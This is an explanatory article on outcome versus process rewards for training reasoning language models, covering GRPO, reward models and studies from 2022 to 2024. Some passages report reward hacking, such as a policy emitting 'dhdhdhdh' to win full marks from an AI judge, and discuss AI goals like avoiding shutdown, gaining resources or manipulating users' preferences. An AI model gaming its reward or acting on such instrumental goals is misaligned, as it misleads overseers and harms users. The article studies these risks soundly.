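# Outcome rewards and process rewards in training reasoning language models

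## How a reasoning model is trained by reward

A reasoning language model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Given an algebra problem or a faulty program, it first tries approaches, does calculations and checks its work in text that is sometimes tens of thousands of words long. This text is called the chain of thought. Developers improve it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a scoring system rates the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-rated attempts more likely.

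An outcome reward scores only the final result of an attempt, while a process reward scores each step. In 2023, process rewards looked like the stronger and safer option. By 2025, the leading published training recipes rewarded final answers, and their developers had dropped the models that score steps.

### Making rewarded text more likely

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule for choosing the next piece of text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy, from the first token of reasoning to the last token of the answer. Because the sampling is random, the same policy produces many different rollouts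 on the same problem, some right and some wrong, and training relies on this variation.

Most of the algorithms in use belong to a family called policy gradient methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, boils the family down to a single expression, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and π for the policy. The factor on the right is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make this token more likely at this point in the text. A is a number that measures how well the rollout went. The update makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the model has written "3 × 12 =" and gives the token "36" a probability of 70 per cent and "38" a probability of 5 per cent.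 A rollout that continues with "36" and earns a positive A will raise the 70 per cent a little and lower the combined probability of the alternatives. The expression doesn't supply better tokens than the ones the model tried, so the method can only strengthen or weaken what the policy already produces, at least occasionally, by chance.

The raw reward is a poor choice for A. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a success on a problem the model nearly always solves gets the same weight as a success on one it almost never solves, and failures get no weight. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that problem. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt or a step did than expected. Subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average update but makes individual updates less noisy, which matters a good deal when every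 reward is 0 or 1.

### What the score covers and where it comes from

Developers choose whether to score the whole attempt or each step, and whether the score comes from a fixed rule or a trained model. People tend to conflate these two choices.

A rule-based verifier is a program that checks a result. It can compare the final number in a mathematics attempt with an answer key, or run submitted code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese model that set the pattern for much later work, describes both kinds of check. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, software tools and the environments in which AI agents act as sources of checkable reward.

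The reward can also come from a reward model, usually a language model retrained to output a score. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution.

A reward can be a rule or a learned score, and it can apply to the whole attempt or to each step, so there are four combinations. An answer key is a rule applied to the whole attempt, and an outcome reward model (ORM) gives a learned score for the whole attempt. A process reward model (PRM) gives a learned score for each step. Rules applied to each step are rarer because few kinds of reasoning come in steps that a program can check, but one example is a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each line of a formal proof. The usual comparison between process and outcome rewards sets a learned step score against a rule for final answers. This changes both choices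 at once, so when someone reports that "process rewards failed" or "outcome rewards won", it is often unclear which choice made the difference.

Lambert notes that authors have used "outcome reward model" (ORM) in several senses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an ORM as a scorer of the complete response and adds that on mathematics and code it "reduces to exact-match verification", so the term covers both an answer key and a trained neural network. Below, an ORM is always a trained model.

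A more consequential ambiguity is what a step score measures. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from the mistake on counted as incorrect. The PRM learned to predict these labels, so its score estimates whether the reasoning is sound so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead defines the step score as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer, which is very close to what Uesato and colleagues trained their *outcome* model to predict after each step.

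Scores for a step's soundness often agree with forecasts of whether the model will reach a correct answer. This is particularly true in school mathematics, where a false step usually ruins the answer. But the two scores can differ, because a true remark may do nothing for the chances of success, while an unjustified guess may raise them considerably. A developer who rewards soundness is rewarding the reasoning itself, whereas one who rewards the forecast is still rewarding correct answers, but spreading the reward across the steps.

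A PRM scores each step of a solution, but some uses need a single score for the whole solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the step probabilities together to get the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. A four-step solution with step scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 gets about 0.17, so one doubtful step is enough to give an otherwise good solution a low score.

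### Choosing among attempts and training on them

A developer can use a reward model in two quite different ways, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats both as standard.

The first is reranking, also called best-of-N. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Lightman and colleagues used only this method. They generated every solution with one fixed model, did not try to improve it by reinforcement learning, and judged a reward model by how often its top-ranked solution had the right final answer. In their paper, "process supervision" refers to how they trained the reward model, which later summaries of the result often leave out.

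The other use of a reward model is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. Uesato and colleagues tried this as well as reranking. In their version with step scores, the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, and they kept the one the PRM scored highest and continued from there to the end of the solution. They then trained the policy to imitate the result.

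A reward model that works well for reranking may still work poorly for training. In reranking, it ranks a limited number of ordinary attempts by a policy that hasn't been trained on its scores. Training applies many updates, each of which pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. If some odd kind of text gets an undeserved high score, the policy needs to produce it by chance only a few times before the updates make it common.

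Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an example in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A language model was judging another model's solutions to mathematics problems, and during training the reward suddenly became almost perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge happened to give full marks. Karpathy said that adding the string to the judge's training data as an example of a bad answer would fix that flaw but leave many others. Rules can also be exploited, for example when a set of code tests misses an important case, but an answer key has far fewer flaws to exploit than a network with billions of parameters.

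### GRPO, worked by hand

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many of its successors is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Older practice used a second network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward was still to come, and took that prediction as the baseline. This second network is often about as large as the policy, and training it well is difficult. GRPO does without it. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. For attempt i in a group of n attempts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage is:

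Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it often adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at this problem: "Pens come in boxes of 12. Maria buys 3 boxes and gives away 8 pens. How many does she have left?" A rule-based verifier compares each final number with the correct answer, 28.

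| Attempt | Working | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 8 = 28 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 8 = 26 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 3 + 12 = 15, then 15 − 8 = 7 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3 × 12 = 38, then 38 − 8 = 28 | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

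GRPO then gives that one number to every token of the attempt. Attempt D contains two errors that happen to cancel, and the update makes both more likely. Attempt B makes a mistake only in the subtraction, but its correct multiplication also gets −1. "3 × 12 = 36" receives +1 from attempt A and −1 from attempt B, which roughly cancel, while "3 × 12 = 38" receives +1 from attempt D with no −1 to offset it, so this group alone trains the policy toward the wrong multiplication.

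It does not learn that in the long run, because luck like D's is rare. Most attempts that write 38 will end at 30 and fail, and most that write 36 will succeed, so over many groups training favors the correct product. The individual updates are very noisy, but their average is sound. Karpathy described the procedure to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". A long piece of work yields one number at the end, and the algorithm spreads it over everything that came before.

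Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a success or a failure, and process rewards address it directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a process version of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from its own step to the end. Suppose a faultless PRM scored the attempts above by the first-mistake convention, giving 1 and 1 to A, 1 and 0 to B, and 0 to both steps of C and D. The subtraction in C is correct arithmetic, but it scores 0 because it comes after the mistake. The mean of the eight scores is 0.375 and their standard deviation is about 0.48, so a good step normalises to roughly +1.29 and a bad one to −0.77. The correct multiplication in B now gets about +0.52 instead of −1, and the false one in D gets about −1.55 instead of +1. One group of four is enough to push the policy the right way, provided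 the PRM is right.

A single score has to cover more tokens as attempts get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, puts a typical attempt at about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Attempts by agents, models that use tools over many turns, routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more. Zhang calls the uniform advantage "a crude approximation" that works for shorter attempts. In a long agent run, a bad tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it. A value function is another possible remedy because it can estimate credit for each token without step labels. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) tries to revive this idea by showing the value function other attempts at the same problem, along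 with their scores.

If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, dividing by the standard deviation gives the group extra weight. For example, when just one of 16 attempts succeeds (DeepSeek-R1 used groups of 16), that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division for this reason, though Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard problem may deserve the extra weight.

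### Why the choice interests people concerned with AI risk

Besides the engineering problem of credit assignment, the other reason to care about process rewards comes from arguments about the goals advanced AI systems might develop. Whatever result a system pursues, money and computing power would probably help, and the system will not achieve much if somebody switches it off. This tendency of many different goals to favour the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, is called convergent instrumental pressure.

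A process-based objective is a goal of acting in an approved way, whatever the results. Such a goal seems to create much less of this pressure to gain resources, because having more resources later does not make the current step better. Uesato and colleagues apply a version of this argument to training. An assistant rewarded for its users' total reported satisfaction has an incentive to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators judge each action by itself, a later shift in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. Training therefore does not select for causing such shifts, though they acknowledge that the action may still happen.

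The argument has at least two gaps. First, a model trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. Second, the argument requires step scores to measure conduct, but a process reward model that predicts success rewards any step that makes success more likely. In settings more complex than arithmetic, those steps could include acquiring resources.

Lightman and colleagues call the performance lost by choosing a safer method an alignment tax. They observe that any such tax may hinder adoption of the method, since developers are under pressure to deploy their most capable model. A developer who gives up accuracy for safer training can fall behind competitors.

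## 2022 to 2023: the case for rewarding each step

The argument for rewarding steps came before the evidence. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Seven months later a DeepMind team compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school word problems and found that both led to nearly the same final-answer accuracy. In May 2023 an OpenAI team ran a larger comparison on harder mathematics, where training with step labels gave clearly better results. OpenAI announced that process supervision was both safer and more effective.

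### Ought's argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust every component to improve one overall score, whether or not a person could describe what each component does. In a process-based system, people divide the task into pieces they understand and supervise each piece directly. For example, an AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires, and recommend whatever tends to look good in hindsight. One trained on process would learn to recommend what a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges beforehand to be a good decision.

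They make two claims for rewarding process. The first is that it can be used on tasks where no outcome is available to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to learn whether a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects was right before training on the answer. The same is true of much of public policy and of research on AI safety. Outcome data is plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, so a field that can only train on outcomes will get better at those things first.

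The other claim is that process supervision leaves no outcome measure to game. Developers can't write down an objective like "cause no side effects that people would dislike if they understood them", so they train on a measurable stand-in. A capable enough system will raise that measure in whatever way is easiest, which might mean compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. A supervisor's approval of a step is also a stand-in, since a step can look good without being good. Ought proposes keeping the components small, because a component with little computing power and memory has less room for hidden behavior.

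Both claims depend on splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, which the essay calls the fundamental problem to solve. Ought also wanted separate components with separate jobs, which goes well beyond the experiments that followed. A process reward model (PRM) scores lines of text from one large network, and nobody supervises what happens inside that network. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

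Stuhlmüller and Byun did not assume that process would prevail. They wrote that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them so thoroughly that nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive again. They also explain how this happens. A team starts with meaningful components, then tunes everything to improve an overall metric. As the metric rises, the components gradually lose their original meaning.

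Ought's essay raised the hope that a process-based system might defend itself, because a reviewing component would reject any change that made the parts harder to understand. The essay conceded that this was a narrower prospect than the pull of outcomes. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy asked why the people running such a system would install that rule, given the strong pressure to optimise for the outcome metric. Another reader replied that a system tuned only for outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which its owners would care about even if they cared nothing for larger risks. The experiments matter largely because of this competitive pressure. The essay predicted that impressive results from process feedback could shift researchers' tastes.

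### Grade-school word problems

The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a set of word problems with whole-number answers that reserves 1,319 problems for testing. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correct answers reached with at least one step that human raters judged faulty.

They measured wrong answers separately from bad reasoning behind right answers because a program can detect only the wrong answers. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A policy trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the right answer, but its explanation would be useless to a pupil.

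All the policies started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The most process-based one learned to imitate full human-written solutions from GSM8K. The most outcome-based one had only final answers to learn from, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. The team sampled 96 attempts at each problem, trained the policy to imitate those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Other policies went through a similar cycle in which a reward model selected the attempts to imitate. At test time, every policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the system chose the most common final answer (a majority vote) or weighted the votes by a reward model's scores.

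Unlike the outcome reward model (ORM), which needed only the answer key, the process reward model (PRM) needed human annotators. Ninety-one candidates took a qualifying test, and 21 passed by finding the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. They saw only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, each with a reference solution and three attempts by the model. After the team dropped four annotators who disagreed too often with the others, 1,560 labelled solutions remained, with 9,856 step labels. That was too few to train a PRM from scratch, so the team started from the trained ORM.

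| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Five examples, then ORM as reward | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
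| Human solutions, then ORM as reward | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then PRM as reward | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The approaches had similar error rates on final answers. Without a reward model, the policy that imitated human solutions got 22.3 per cent of answers wrong, against 23.5 per cent for the policy trained on final answers. Final answers also required much less text, at one to four tokens per problem against hundreds for full solutions. The policies differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, 19.8 per cent of those from the policy trained on final answers contained faulty steps, against 11.4 per cent for the imitator. Using an ORM to choose among the first policy's solutions reduced its rate only to 12.4 per cent.

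The trace figures are rough, because each rests on 200 solutions and raters often disagreed about whether mistakes that did not affect the answer should count. The 12.4 per cent for final-answer training falls to 2.1 per cent if both raters must object and rises to 22.8 per cent if one objection is enough. The matching figures for human solutions with a PRM are 0.5 and 6.5 per cent. Outcome training looks three or four times worse under either rule, but when both raters must object, the comparison is between about four bad solutions and one.

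The paper's headline result is a fall in trace error from 14.0 per cent to 3.4, but this does not measure the gain from step rewards. The 14.0 is the error of PaLM, an earlier and much larger Google model that had only seen some examples in its prompt. In the results table, the 3.4 comes from a policy that started from human solutions and then trained against the *outcome* reward model. The paper's conclusion credits it to PRM reranking, for which the table gives 3.5. The difference of 0.1 is noise, so once a policy had human solutions to start from, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did as well for the reasoning as one trained on step labels.

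### How an answer key taught step-checking

The reason seems to be that the ORM learned to judge the steps themselves. It predicted, after each step of a solution, whether the final answer would be right. Uesato and colleagues found that these predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time and the ORM's own training labels only 77 per cent.

Part of that gap is unsurprising. If a solution goes wrong at step five, the ORM's training label for step two is "incorrect", but the error isn't yet visible at step two, so "correct" is a sensible prediction if the reasoning so far is sound. This explanation doesn't apply to the last step, where the two labels differ only when bad reasoning has reached a right answer. Even there, the ORM's predictions agreed more with the human labels than with its training labels.

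The team's explanation is that a network can spot a false step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. This shortcut works in arithmetic because a false step nearly always makes the final answer wrong. A network that uses it will also give low scores to solutions that reach the right answer through false steps, even though its training labels mark them as correct. In effect, the network learned a rough version of step-checking from labels based only on the answer key. That would also explain why policies trained against the ORM did better than policies trained directly on final answers, which is surprising because the ORM only approximates the answer key.

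Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting the same result elsewhere, because it depends on bad steps making the outcome worse. Where manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction, training an ORM on satisfaction would not teach it to score manipulation lower. They generally advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback where it doesn't. They added that process feedback requires more expertise from the people giving it. Engineers can score a chip layout by its power use and area without knowing how to design one, but judging the design step by step takes an expert.

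When the DeepMind team trained policies against a PRM, step scores gave no advantage over training against an ORM. With reward models weighting the votes, the ORM-trained policy had 12.7 per cent final-answer error and the PRM-trained policy had 12.9 per cent. When each policy wrote a single solution, always taking its most probable next token, the errors were 31.2 per cent for the ORM-trained policy and 34.4 per cent for the PRM-trained one. These results are weak evidence because the PRM had few labels and was initialized from the ORM.

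### PRM800K and harder mathematics

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI thought outcome and process rewards had performed equally well because there were too few labels and the test was too easy. They moved to MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, used models built from GPT-4, and collected many more step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

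The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step, a rule meant partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels fair. An outcome label on a wrong solution shows that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. For scoring, the team counted neutral steps as positive, so the PRM's scores measured correctness rather than progress. Counting them as negative lowered the final result by less than one percentage point.

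Labelling an obviously broken solution teaches the PRM little, so the team mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current PRM. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these. The team periodically retrained the PRM and searched again. As a result, only about 14 per cent of the labelled solutions end in a right answer. In smaller trials, the team estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

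Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by reranking. A fixed generator model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2 per cent of problems, the ORM's on 72.4 per cent, and the majority vote on 69.6 per cent.

The PRM's lead also widened as the number of solutions grew. A larger set is more likely to include a rare correct solution, but also a wrong one that the reward model overrates. One hand-picked problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solves it about once in a thousand attempts, so perhaps two of the 1,860 solutions were right. A majority vote could hardly find them, but the PRM ranked a correct one first. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because it overrated some of the additional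 wrong ones, while the PRM's performance held steady. The PRM also made mistakes. In a problem about two people exchanging coloured balls, it accepted a plausible miscount that halved the number of favourable cases.

The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent physics, calculus, chemistry and mathematics exams, which were published too late to be in the models' training data. It scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 for the ORM and 61.3 for majority voting. The ORM did worse than majority voting on physics, calculus and chemistry.

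### Why step labels won this time

Lightman and colleagues point out that the two reward models in their main comparison differed in their training data as well as their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM had trained on ten times as many solutions, but ordinary ones, while the PRM had trained on solutions chosen to be difficult.

A second experiment removed this difference. The team trained three series of much smaller reward models on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The first series received step labels up to the first mistake. The second received one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if every step passed. The third received one label per solution based on the answer key. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem, followed by the PRM's single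 labels and then those based on the answer key.

The ordering shows that the advantage of rewarding each step has two sources. Part of it comes from rejecting solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning, which a check against the answer key accepts. A careful judge can provide this part with a single verdict on the whole solution. The rest comes from knowing where the mistake is. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a reward model learns very little from one more solution marked wrong.

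The second part of the gap may not be permanent. In a talk two months later, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that "a lot more data" might close it. If he was right, outcome labels can teach what step labels teach, but more slowly. Outcome labels also cost almost nothing where there is an answer key, while these step labels are expensive. The amount of data also reconciles the two studies. The OpenAI team's curves suggest that a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, as the DeepMind team had found, and that process supervision pulls ahead only when step labels are plentiful.

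Later work on reranking has narrowed the finding without overturning it. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found PRMs competitive in mathematics when the reasoning is short and the step labels are clean. It recommends ORMs when labels are noisy or when solutions recover from earlier mistakes, because PRMs tend to miss the recovery. PRM800K had short solutions and careful labels, but its labeling stopped at the first mistake, so a PRM trained on it could not learn what a recovery looks like. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) combined outcome and step scores, and selected solutions best when it weighted the outcome score heavily. The step scores mainly helped separate solutions that the outcome score could not.

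### The "negative alignment tax"

Ought had worried that developers would abandon process supervision if it carried an alignment tax, meaning that it made their systems weaker. OpenAI's announcement of 31 May 2023, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, reported that the method instead "incurs a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". On this account, the safer method also performed better, so developers would adopt it out of self-interest.

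Lightman and colleagues used the step labels only to rerank solutions, not to train the model that generated them. The announcement's opening suggests otherwise, since it says OpenAI had trained a model to a new state of the art "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The team did fine-tune the generator for one light round on MATH problems, to make it write one step per line. For that they kept only solutions with the right final answer, so the only rule used to select the generator's own MATH solutions was based on outcomes.

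In his talk, Lightman said it was an open question how to use the labels to train a better solver. He found it curious that the same kind of model that could learn to identify false steps kept writing them.

The experiment supports the claim that, given many solutions from one fixed model, a process reward model (PRM) trained on plentiful human step labels picks correct answers more often than an outcome reward model (ORM). This can fairly be read as a negative alignment tax already, because the generator and PRM deployed as one system would beat the same generator with an ORM, using the same amount of computation for sampling.

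OpenAI's wording suggests that a policy trained on step rewards would be both safer and more capable, but its experiment didn't produce evidence for that claim. The closest evidence in 2023 came from DeepMind, where PRM-trained policies did no better than ORM-trained ones. Success at reranking could not settle the question because training carries a risk of reward hacking, which *VeriGate* (2026) notes for PRMs in particular.

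The experiment also didn't test the "safer" half of the claim. Both reward models chose from the same solutions by the same generator, so the set-up could not make the generator's reasoning more readable or more honest. The score counted only correct final answers, not how often the chosen solutions had faulty steps, which the DeepMind team had measured. A reader who posted *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* on the forum LessWrong made much the same complaint, that the results concerned capabilities and related to safety only by analogy. The safety case still rested on the argument that Ought and others had made in advance, which may be a good one but is not supported by a score on MATH.

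Neither study tested the tasks for which Ought most wanted process supervision. Grade-school problems and competition problems both have answer keys, and both teams used them to judge which method worked better. Lightman thought step-checking should suit mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare, but he expected it would be hard to find people able to check them.

The announcement left out the effort and money that labelling took. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Lightman's co-author Jan Leike, separates lost performance from a development tax, which is the extra effort and money that alignment takes, including pay for human feedback, and from a tax in the delay before release. In the experiment, the performance tax was negative for one system on one subject, but the development tax was clearly positive. OpenAI had to recruit doctoral students in mathematics and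 physics to do the labelling, and harder problems would require people with rarer expertise. When asked in July 2023 whether models could label the steps instead, Lightman said that he was exploring the idea and that the results so far were inconclusive.

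## 2023 to 2024: training against automatic step scores

By December 2023, a team from Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions could label steps automatically, using an answer key instead of human annotators. Automatic labels made step scores cheap enough to use widely as rewards in reinforcement learning. Over the following year, some teams reported modest gains, while another found that its model was filling solutions with one-word steps and emoji.

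### Labelling a step by finishing the solution many times

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they had a language model, called the completer, finish the solution from that step several times, and a program compared each final answer with the answer key. Because these estimates come from repeated random sampling, they are called Monte Carlo step labels.

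The team tried two ways of turning the results into labels. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The team trained its process reward model (PRM) on hard labels, mainly because they fitted into ordinary language-model training.

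The team used eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. When the PRM was used to rerank 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, its top choice was correct on 44.5 per cent of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4 per cent for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4 per cent for a majority vote. It also beat a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang and colleagues attributed this to having four times as much data, and to OpenAI's labellers having judged solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in their tests.

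Automatic step labels require less human work than hand labelling, but they still take a lot of computation. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gives the example of a ten-step solution, which takes 80 extra solutions to label if eight continuations are sampled for each step. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, avoided this extra sampling. They trained a verifier on final answers, as Uesato and colleagues had, and marked a step as wrong when the verifier's confidence dropped sharply at that step. With the threshold set at a fall of one half, this method caught about 90 per cent of the solutions containing a false equation. They used the resulting labels to train a better verifier for choosing among answers, not to train a policy.

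To check the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels based on four continuations agreed with the human labels 86 per cent of the time, but using more continuations made the agreement worse. A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. If the completer recovers from a false step one time in ten, that step has a 34 per cent chance of being labelled 1 with four continuations and a 57 per cent chance with eight. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

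Human labels are not a perfect standard either. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from DeepSeek, states that about 20 per cent of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong. A more awkward problem is that Monte Carlo labels depend on the completer as well as the step. A good step can get a low label because the completer is bad at what comes next. Larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, and a completer that had not seen the questions in training gave noticeably worse labels.

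### A useful step need not be a correct one

Math-Shepherd labels each step by whether it is likely to lead to the correct final answer, not by whether the step is sound. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls such step rewards value-based, as opposed to correctness-based. It is easy to construct a case where the two kinds of reward differ.

The answer to the problem "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is the largest area it can have?" is 25. One solution begins, "Every rectangle with a perimeter of 20 is a square, so each side is 5." This is false, since a 9 by 1 rectangle also has a perimeter of 20. But the completer only has to multiply 5 by 5, so all eight continuations might reach 25, giving a soft label of 1. Another solution begins, "Let the sides be x and 10 − x, so the area is x(10 − x)." This is correct, but the completer still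 has to find the maximum. If it fails in three of eight attempts, the soft label is 0.625, lower than the false step's. Under hard labels the two steps get the same score, while a human labeller following OpenAI's instructions would mark the false one negative and the correct one positive.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition introduces some noise but found that the PRM worked well anyway. That is a reasonable defense when the PRM is used to pick right answers, since a reranker should favor steps that make the right answer more likely. It is a weaker defense with respect to Ought's two claims. Monte Carlo labels require an answer key for every training problem, so they can't be used for tasks with no known outcome, and a model can still game the match with that key.

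### Modest gains over learned outcome rewards

Wang and colleagues next used their PRM to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a value function as its baseline. One policy received a PRM score at the end of every step, and another received a single ORM score at the end of the solution. A third policy learned to imitate its own sampled solutions that had reached the right answer. The table gives the percentage of problems each policy solved when it generated one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token.

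| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Imitating its own right answers | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with ORM score | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with step scores | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step scores beat the ORM in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. This was the first reasonably clear sign that a PRM could help in training as well as in reranking. DeepMind's earlier attempt had found no advantage.

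The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. Before PPO, using the PRM to choose among 256 Mistral solutions gave 37.3 per cent accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1 per cent for a majority vote. After PPO, the majority vote did better, with 42.3 per cent against 41.1 for the PRM. Wang and colleagues thought the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. *DeepSeekMath* tried to fix this problem on a 7-billion-parameter model by retraining the reward model on the new policy's solutions mixed with 10 per cent of older data. Two rounds of retraining helped, with most of the improvement coming in the first.

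*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO and compared its outcome and process versions on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both versions took their scores from reward models trained on data built with the Math-Shepherd method, not from the rule-based checks DeepSeek later became known for. The process version did better on both GSM8K and MATH. The paper shows this result only as curves, but a later paper by other researchers puts the gain at 1 to 2 per cent.

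A smaller experiment gave more mixed results. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and reward models of 300 million parameters. They combined each solution's step scores into a single reward, given at the end of the solution. On GSM8K, using the highest step score worked best, with a relative improvement of 33 per cent over the starting model, while the ORM did not help. On MATH, every PRM version made the policy worse, but the ORM raised accuracy by about 18 per cent in relative terms.

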